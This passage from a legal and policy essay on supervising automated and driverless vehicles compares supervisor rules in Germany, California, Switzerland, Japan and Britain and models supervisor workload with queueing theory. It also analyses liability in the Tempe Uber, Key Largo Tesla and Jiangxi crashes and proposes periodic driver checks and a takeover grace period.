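Before a vehicle leaves the minimal-risk state, the ordinance also requires the supervisor to find out what triggered that state and whether it was necessary, and to record the result. If a defect was the cause, the supervisor must take over driving manually until it is repaired. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it must leave the road immediately, and the investigation follows later using the stored data. Bitkom considers this last rule too strict because a conventional car that breaks down may stay at the roadside if it is properly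 parked.

The supervisor needs an engineering degree or a technician's diploma, training from the manufacturer, a licence for the class of vehicle, and no more than three penalty points. The supervisor may use helpers with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These helpers must train with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Level 3 drivers get no such practice, though they may have only seconds to deal with a real fault.

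Germany requires permanent monitoring during trials. A reliable driver must supervise an automated vehicle being tested, and a driverless one must have a technical supervisor on site who can override the system. The reasoning is the same as for California's prototype rule. Bitkom wants driverless trials too, first for vehicles that have technical approval and are waiting for approval of their operating area.

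Once the trials end, the law relies on the vehicle to alert the supervisor. If the vehicle misreads a road crew's cones and drives on, it sends no signal to the control room, and the supervisor has no duty to act. A supervisor watching the video could deactivate the vehicle, but the law does not require anyone to watch.

### Remote drivers and remote assistants

The German supervisor advises a vehicle that drives itself, whereas a remote driver steers and brakes the vehicle in real time through cameras and a radio link. SAE International distinguishes the two roles in its standard and calls the advisory one remote assistance.

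Remote driving requires much closer monitoring than remote assistance. A remote driver must watch one vehicle continuously, like any other driver, and any delay in the link adds to their reaction time. With a delay of a quarter of a second, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres before the driver sees what its cameras saw. A remote assistant can take half a minute to think, because the vehicle is normally stationary. If the link fails, a remotely driven vehicle is left without a driver, but an assisted vehicle still has its automated driving system.

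Germany regulates remote driving and driverless vehicles separately. *Bericht aus Deutschland* (Ortgiese, 2025), an overview of German developments, lists a 2025 ordinance on remote driving alongside the AFGBV, which covers driverless vehicles.

California's 2018 rules for driverless tests defined a single role, the "remote operator", who monitored the vehicle and might or might not be able to drive it. In April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants and set training and licensing requirements for both. Licensing matters in practice because assistants can work from other countries. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, has used assistants in the Philippines.

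The Californian rules also require two-way communication links with a response time of 30 seconds, so that police officers or firefighters at the scene can reach the company. This suits requests such as moving a stationary robotaxi off a fire hose, but it is far too slow to prevent a crash and isn't meant to. Bitkom recommends California's arrangements for emergency services as a model because the German ordinance has no specific rules on how crews at the scene should deal with the vehicle or its supervisor.

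Switzerland's counterpart to the technical supervisor is an operator in a control centre, who supervises driverless vehicles under Article 34 of the country's ordinance on automated driving. These vehicles may use only routes that the authorities have approved. The ordinance also requires the system to cope with every traffic scenario within its design domain, so the operator should not be needed to avert a collision. "Supervise" is therefore more naturally read as dealing with the cases the vehicle passes to the operator than as watching constantly.

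Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 services under a permit, with a supervisor who either rides in the vehicle or sits at remote monitoring equipment. This equipment must show the vehicle, the road and the traffic around it. The remote supervisor must monitor whether the equipment is working and end the automated operation if it is not. Of the rules compared here, this one most plainly requires a person to keep checking a machine, though that machine is the monitoring equipment, not the vehicle's driving system.

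The first such service runs in the town of Eiheiji, where one supervisor oversees three small electric carts that travel at up to 12 km/h. In October 2023 one of the carts touched an unattended bicycle beside its track, which its recognition software had failed to identify. A working video link helps with such a failure only if someone is watching the right picture at the right moment, which is difficult even with three slow carts.

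In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators of vehicles that have no user-in-charge. The operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, including those the vehicle does not signal. This duty can hardly require constant watching, because a vehicle that needed constant watching would fail the Act's self-driving test. Regulations will have to settle how an operator should detect problems that the vehicle does not report.

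The British operator can be a company, whereas the German supervisor must be a human being. The German government feared that an institution's internal organisation might interfere with the duties. Bitkom cites the British model and wants to allow companies as well, with employees doing the individual tasks on the company's behalf.

### One supervisor and twenty vehicles

The German memorandum allows one supervisor to look after several vehicles, with no set maximum, provided that the supervisor can still perform their duties for each one. The number a supervisor can handle depends mostly on how often each vehicle sends a request for help and how long it takes to answer.

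Suppose one supervisor looks after 20 shuttles. A shuttle that raises an alert stops and waits, and the supervisor handles alerts one at a time. Each alert takes an assumed average of three minutes to resolve, with some much shorter and some much longer.

Queueing theory has a standard model for this, in which one mechanic repairs a fixed number of machines. Let *a* be the number of alerts per vehicle for each hour of driving, and *s* the average handling time in hours. For a fleet of *n* vehicles, *Wₙ* is the average time a vehicle stands still after an alert, *Xₙ* is the number of alerts per hour in the whole fleet, and *Lₙ* is the average number of vehicles standing. If handling times follow an exponential distribution, then

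*Wₙ* = *s* (1 + *Lₙ₋₁*)

*Xₙ* = *n* / (1/*a* + *Wₙ*)

*Lₙ* = *Xₙ* *Wₙ*

The calculation starts from *L₀* = 0 and adds one vehicle at a time, up to 20. The first line holds because, when a vehicle raises an alert, the average number of others ahead of it is the same as it would be if that vehicle were absent.

| Each vehicle raises an alert | Supervisor busy | Alerts that arrive while the supervisor is busy | Average wait for the supervisor | Vehicles standing, on average |
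|---|---|---|---|---|
| every 10 hours | 10% | 9% | 19 s | 0.1 |
| every 4 hours | 25% | 23% | 54 s | 0.3 |
| every 2 hours | 48% | 46% | 2 min 20 s | 0.9 |
| every hour | 84% | 81% | 8 min 20 s | 3.2 |
| every 30 minutes | nearly always | nearly all | 27 min | 10 |

Alerts overlap long before the supervisor is fully occupied. With one alert per vehicle every two hours, the supervisor is free more than half the time, but nearly half of the alerts arrive while they are dealing with another vehicle. Doubling that rate more than triples the wait. At two alerts per vehicle every hour, half the fleet is stopped in the road at any moment.

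The average understates the disruption a single long case causes. If a shuttle breaks down and the supervisor spends half an hour calming passengers, arranging a tow and finding the cause, the other 19 vehicles will raise nearly five alerts in that time, at a rate of one per vehicle every two hours. A lone supervisor would also struggle to meet a 30-second limit like California's. Even if calls from the fire brigade went to the front of the queue, about 40% of them would wait more than 30 seconds for the current case to finish.

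The model assumes that vehicles raise alerts independently, which is optimistic. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human. So many requests came in at once that they piled up, and some cars blocked the streets while they waited. If all 20 shuttles in the example stopped at the same moment, the last would wait 57 minutes.

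Sharing the work among supervisors would make it less likely that an alert arrives when nobody is free. If each vehicle sent one alert every two hours, a supervisor responsible for 20 vehicles would be busy when 46% of alerts arrived. If ten supervisors shared 200 vehicles, which is the same number per person, all ten would be busy for only about 3% of alerts. This is a good argument for Bitkom's organisation-based model, or at least for generous use of the German rule that lets a supervisor work with qualified helpers.

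Real alert rates are hard to find, but they seem to fall within the range in the table. In November 2023, Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, reported that its cars were in contact with remote assistants 2 to 4% of the time in complex city traffic. For 20 cars, that would keep one assistant busy 40 to 80% of the time. Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and reported answering 98% of requests within three seconds, which is possible only with a shared pool. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or more than 40 cars per assistant. This suggests that the cars now request help less often or that each request takes less time.

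None of these assistants could watch all their vehicles. A supervisor who did nothing else could give each of 20 vehicles three minutes of attention an hour. If each check lasted four seconds, the supervisor would return to each vehicle every 80 seconds, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 1.1 kilometres in that time. Under the earlier model of check intervals, checks that far apart would catch about 2% of fast silent problems, even if the supervisor could stop the vehicle within five seconds. The supervisor would also stop these checks whenever an alert came in.

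A law that required constant watching would therefore need close to one person per vehicle, and an operator paying for that might as well put the person in the driver's seat, where there is no radio delay and the brakes are within reach. Between alerts, a control room can reasonably check its vehicles in turn. A supervisor with 20 vehicles who is free half the time could look at each one for a minute about every 40 minutes. A minute is long enough to notice that a shuttle keeps drifting to one side of its lane or that heavy snow is falling on the route. None of the German supervisor's four duties requires these checks.

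## Who is responsible when a check is missed

Suppose the commuter's Level 3 car enters long roadworks at 100 km/h. It follows the old white lines, detects nothing unusual and makes no takeover request. Eighty seconds later it hits a works lorry and injures a road worker. The commuter was reading email on a fixed screen and last looked up two minutes before the crash, when the road was still clear.

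The car travelled 2.2 kilometres in those 80 seconds, so a driver who looked up early would have had plenty of time to see the cones and take over. To decide whether the commuter was negligent, a court has to establish what care the law required, whether the commuter took it, and whether taking it would have prevented the injury, and the answers depend on which monitoring duty applied.

| The driver's duty | Did the commuter break it? | Would keeping it have prevented the crash? |
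|---|---|---|
| Watch the road continuously | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Be ready to answer a request | No | No, because no request came |
| Act on obvious circumstances, judged by what reaches somebody who is reading | Probably not | Only if a rough surface or a horn gave the problem away |
| Act on obvious circumstances, and look up now and then | Arguably | Probably |
| Check every minute | Yes | Yes, with about a minute to spare |
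| Check every five minutes | No | No, because the next check was three minutes away |

Responsibility is clear under the one-minute rule here only because of the timing. The commuter should have looked up a minute before the crash, when the car had been in the roadworks for 20 seconds. If the car had entered the roadworks only 30 seconds before the crash, the commuter would have seen a clear road at that check, and the next check would have been due at the moment of impact. The commuter would still have broken the rule and could fairly be fined, but the missed check would not have caused the injury.

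Often nobody will know when the problem began. In the interval model, checking every minute catches 58% of medium-speed problems in time, and checking every five minutes catches 18%. An English civil court asks whether the missed check more likely than not caused the harm. On those figures alone, failing to check every minute would count as a cause, but failing to check every five minutes would not. Courts are rightly wary of deciding cases on bare statistics, and 58% is far too low for a criminal conviction.

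### Who pays the road worker

In Germany the road worker can get compensation without proving any of this. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a car is liable for injuries it causes in operation, even if nobody was at fault. There is an exception for force majeure, but a driving system misreading roadworks is unlikely to count as that. The keeper's compulsory insurance pays the compensation. Since 2017, the limit for deaths and injuries in one event has been ten million euros, instead of the usual five, if an automated driving function caused the damage.

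The driver is liable too, under section 18, which presumes fault. The commuter can rebut this presumption by showing that they did what the law required, or that their fault did not cause the damage. If the duty is only to answer requests, a log showing no request provides most of the evidence they need. Under a rule requiring a check every minute, the commuter would have to show that they looked up, without a witness if they were reading alone in the car, or that looking would have made no difference.

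The presumption of fault is less of a burden on drivers than it might seem, because the same insurance normally covers the keeper and the driver. That insurance does not help an injured driver, however, because the Act excludes people who were operating the car from the keeper's strict liability. The driver would probably have to claim against the manufacturer, whose lawyers would bring up the missed check. In a criminal case there is no presumption of fault, so the prosecutor has to prove both the negligence and its consequences.

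Technical supervisors of driverless vehicles have a legal advantage over drivers because section 18 does not apply to them. A person injured by a driverless shuttle can claim compensation from its keeper, but can hold the supervisor liable only by proving that the supervisor was at fault. The keeper must also insure the supervisor.

In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting it drive itself when that was not appropriate. That exception concerns the decision to switch the system on, so it would not obviously cover a driver who switched it on when it was appropriate and then forgot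 to look up.

### What the British immunity covers

The user-in-charge of an authorised car in Britain would have a simple defence to a charge of careless driving after the roadworks crash. Under section 47 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. It does not matter that they had not looked up for two minutes, or that they heard horns and ignored them.

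The immunity can continue after the handover. If the car hands back control two seconds before it would reach the lorry, and its earlier driving causes the collision, the person is liable only if their driving after the handover fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver in those circumstances. This protects a person who takes over and brakes too late, but not one who goes back to their email after taking over.

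Section 48 lists the exceptions:

- The immunity ends when the transition period after a takeover request runs out. It survives if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with a user who did not respond.
- It does not cover offences about where the car has stopped, if the user chooses to walk away from it there.
- It does not cover unpaid tolls and charges.
- It does not cover a user who, by deliberately interfering with the car's equipment, makes it drive itself somewhere it is not authorised to, or who knows that somebody else has done so.

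Apart from the immunity, the user-in-charge counts as the driver. A user-in-charge who is drunk or unlicensed can still commit an offence, because the Act excludes a driver's condition and qualifications from the "way in which a vehicle is driven". A criminal defendant who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had run out, which in practice means producing the car's data.

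There is also a new offence of using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state. A user-in-charge commits it if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the self-driving feature was engaged. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle's dangerous state causes a death. Because the test applies only when the feature is engaged, a driver who engages it with a camera hanging from its bracket may be guilty, but one whose camera comes loose ten minutes later is not.

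Parliament would have to change the law to accommodate a periodic check. A driver who missed one could argue that the resulting crash arose from the way the car was driven, and that section 47 therefore protects them. Section 50 lets the government change or clarify how existing traffic laws apply to users-in-charge, but that looks too narrow to create a new duty to look up. No court has tested these provisions, because Britain had not authorised any vehicle under the Act by summer 2026.

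### Tempe: the operator's phone and the company's checks

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across the road outside a crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system, and its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been in charge of it for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

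Vasquez was supposed to catch such errors. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that she had looked away from the road for at least the last five seconds. At 39 mph, the car travelled nearly 90 metres in that time. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone instead of the road for more than a third of the time, and she had reportedly been streaming a television show, which broke Uber's rules (The Verge, 2019).

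The NTSB found that the probable cause of the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency.

Uber's policy was to check on its operators by reviewing logs and dashboard-camera footage at random, but the company could not give the investigators any records showing whether or when it had checked for phone use. If Vasquez had also used her phone on earlier shifts, reviewing the footage from those shifts might have revealed the problem before Herzberg died.

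Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Green's *Death By Uber 4* objects that investigators named Vasquez as the cause and Uber as a contributor, even though she had completed the same test route 72 times, which in Green's view made a loss of vigilance inevitable. This is a good argument about an operator who watches an uneventful road and stops taking it in, but it is weaker for one who streams a television show. Still, a company that sends people round the same route 72 times should expect some of them to pick up a phone.

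### Key Largo: a third of the blame for Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot assistance system on. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, ran the stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

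The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes data showing that the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible alert and did not brake. McGee had pressed the accelerator, and the car had shown a message that its cruise control would not brake. It gave no further alert for more than a minute. Then, 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot switched itself off with only a visual alert, which was of little use because McGee was looking at the floor.

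McGee had also been a poor supervisor of Autopilot. In three months of owning the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car locked him out of Autopilot for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the final trip, he had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second.

McGee admitted that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed, if he had been watching. He accepted that driving safely was his responsibility, but testified that he expected the car to avoid a collision. According to Stempel (2025), the judge ruled before trial that his admission did not automatically make him solely responsible.

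In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026). In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The victims' side replied in September that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car was not defective (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The verdict may therefore be overturned.

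The central issue in the case was product liability, which considers the product's condition as well as how someone used it. Florida courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The victims argued that the car should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored the driver with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The owner's manual limited the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could activate it on the two-lane road where McGee crashed.

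The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which business groups filed in support of Tesla, replies that none of these features was customary in 2019, the year whose standards apply to the car under Florida law. It adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane could have made cars brake when there was no threat, and that manufacturers have a reason not to offer new safety features if they must pay whenever somebody misuses one.

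The point about phantom braking seems fair. But General Motors had been selling a Cadillac since 2017 with a driver-monitoring camera and a system that worked only on mapped highways, so two of the three features were available, though not common. After an earlier fatal Tesla crash, the NTSB had also recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit such systems to suitable conditions and improve how they detect whether drivers are engaged.

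For other drivers, the 67% share of fault assigned to the driver matters more than the size of the award. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. With the same split of fault, a driver suing Tesla would collect nothing in most American states, because their rules bar claimants who bear most of the blame, even when the defect is serious enough for a nine-figure verdict.

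### Jiangxi, and the missing Level 3 case

In October 2025, a Changan crashed in Jiangxi after its driver had let go of the wheel for about 13 seconds. The official report blamed over-reliance on the assistance system. That may well be accurate, but it is only a partial explanation, because the car's design and its maker's advertising influence how much people rely on the system. China's mandatory standard of August 2026 partly addresses these influences by requiring cars to monitor the driver more closely.

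In the Tempe, Key Largo and Jiangxi cases, the driver had to supervise the car constantly. Vasquez was testing a prototype, and the other two were driving Level 2 cars. No court seems to have ruled on a Level 3 driver who missed a silent fault, let alone on one who skipped a periodic check.

A 2018 Swiss case involving a Tesla driver may be the closest guidance on how courts treat misplaced trust. Meyer and Zurkinden report that a court in the canton of Bern gave the driver a relatively mild sentence because the driver had trusted the technology too much. They conclude that a maker's promises can reduce the punishment but don't remove the driver's duties. Breaches of the new Swiss duties for drivers of automated cars fall under the same penal provision as other traffic offences, so a judge could presumably treat a Level 3 driver's misplaced trust the same way.

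EU product liability law could also matter more for Level 3 than it has for Level 2. Under this law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and its manufacturer is liable even without negligence. A new directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and lets courts presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. People are surely entitled to expect that a car approved to drive itself will either recognise long roadworks or stop. The manufacturer's best defence would be that the driver should have looked up, and a statutory duty to check would make this defence much stronger.

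### What the car's records can prove

The roadworks crash would leave good evidence on some points and almost none on others. Regulation 157 requires the car to log when the system is switched on and off, each takeover request and its cause, emergency and minimal-risk manoeuvres, severe faults and detected collisions. The log would show that the system was driving and made no takeover request. If the driver's only duty is to respond to such requests, a court would need little else.

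German law requires similar records of the time and place of each change of control, each request for the driver to take over, and each technical fault. The records must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The keeper must arrange for others to get the data if they need it for a claim arising from the accident.

A silent fault leaves no log entry because the car has not detected it. To work out when the fault began, an expert would need raw sensor data, if the car kept any, or the road authority's records of where the cones stood. The manufacturer usually has the best access to the sensor data, but it also has an interest in the result of the analysis. According to Marquette University Law School, there were suggestions at the Benavides trial that Tesla had deleted crash data that its cars would otherwise keep.

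The log doesn't record where the driver was looking, and the car's availability checks don't require the driver to look at the road. A commuter who looked up every minute and one who never looked up would leave identical records. In a German civil case, where the driver is presumed to be at fault, this hurts careful drivers because they can't prove what they did. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove fault, so the missing record helps careless drivers.

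A driver monitoring system that tracks the eyes could show whether the driver was watching the road, as the camera did in Tempe. But a continuous recording of someone's face would also reveal other things, such as who was in the car and how tired they looked. The EU regulation that requires distraction warnings in new cars does not allow the warning systems' data to be used as a record of where drivers looked. The systems may keep data only as long as they need it for the warning, must delete it immediately after processing, and may not give third parties access to it. Such a record would therefore need a separate legal basis.

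The car could log a driver's checks without storing pictures. It could record only the time at which it recognised each completed check, keep the last ten minutes (ten timestamps at one check a minute), and save them if there is a crash. A careful driver would then have evidence of checking, and the police could not use the camera to find out who had been in the car on an earlier day. The log could still be wrong. If the camera missed one look in twenty because of sunglasses or low sun, a driver who checked every minute for an hour would appear to have skipped three checks, so a court should not give much weight to a single gap.

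### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the worry behind many of these cases, that human operators take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers. Two of Elish's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public blame fell on operators and pilots who had to make sense of confusing automation during an emergency.

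Tempe fits the pattern fairly well, because only the person in the driver's seat faced criminal charges. Key Largo fits less well, because the jury gave most of the fault to the driver but also found against the manufacturer and imposed heavy punitive damages on it. Unlike a criminal court, which judges only the defendant before it, an American civil jury can divide the blame.

A duty to check could turn drivers into a crumple zone, absorbing blame that now falls on the manufacturer. A commuter who only has to be ready to take over is not at fault for a silent failure, so the manufacturer cannot shift blame to them. If the law required a look every minute, the manufacturer could use any missed look to argue for a smaller share of the liability. Suppose half the drivers in silent-failure crashes had missed a check that mattered, and courts gave each of them two-thirds of the fault. The manufacturer's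 bill for those crashes would fall by a third without the car getting any safer, and so would its financial incentive to prevent silent failures.

Meyer and Zurkinden defend drivers with the principle that people are not guilty if they could not have acted otherwise. They argue that liability for every crash would punish people for the outcome alone. But the same principle can also support holding drivers responsible for a missed check, because anyone who is awake and in the driver's seat can look up from a screen when a chime sounds. That is much easier than watching an empty road attentively for an hour, which experiments suggest many people can't do. A prompted check is therefore a fairer demand than the constant supervision that the law already requires at Level 2. An unprompted check is less fair, because people lose track of time.

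Meyer and Zurkinden also discuss permitted risk. The law allows traffic despite its dangers, within limits set by legislators, approval authorities and courts. When legislators leave those limits vague, judges set them after a crash, when someone has already been hurt. A law that stated how often drivers must look up would settle part of this in advance. Under a one-minute rule, a driver who had looked up 40 seconds before the crash could say they had complied, and a prosecutor would need evidence more specific than the crash itself to show otherwise.

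The usual argument for the duty is that the driver benefits from the system. The commuter chooses to use it and gets 18 minutes of free time on the motorway. A four-second look every minute takes up a little over one of those minutes. The road worker gets no free time but bears some of the risk, so it seems reasonable to expect a small effort from the person who benefits.

I find this argument less persuasive if the driver does not know what the monitoring is supposed to catch. A driver who agrees to watch the road has not agreed to answer for a system limit described on page 214 of the manual. The manufacturer also benefits from the sale, and it knows far more about how the system fails. The argument supports a modest duty with a modest penalty, such as a fine for ignoring repeated prompts, but it does not support moving the cost of a hidden fault from the manufacturer to the driver.

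### A grace period

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and the engineer Philip Koopman propose that drivers should not be held legally responsible for a crash during at least the first ten seconds after a takeover request. Responsibility would stay on the side of the automated system during that time. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

Ten seconds matches the minimum wait in Regulation 157, but it works better as a minimum than as a fixed limit because some people take longer to respond. Britain's immunity already works similarly in criminal cases, since it lasts until the transition period ends.

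In the roadworks crash, the car issued no takeover request, so the ten-second grace period would never have started and the commuter would not be responsible. That result is right if the driver's only duty is to respond. If the driver also has a duty to check, the grace period could start when the car prompts the driver to look. If the prompt came a minute before the crash and the commuter had four seconds to look and ten to take over, the grace period would end 46 seconds before the impact. From then on, the commuter would share responsibility with the manufacturer, because the car was still driving itself when it hit the lorry.

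The car need not wait that long. If the driver ignored the prompt, the car could issue a takeover request, much as Regulation 157 already requires when a driver shows no sign of being available. If the driver did not respond, the car would begin to stop about ten seconds after the request. In this case, it would begin roughly 46 seconds before reaching the lorry, and braking from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about seven seconds.
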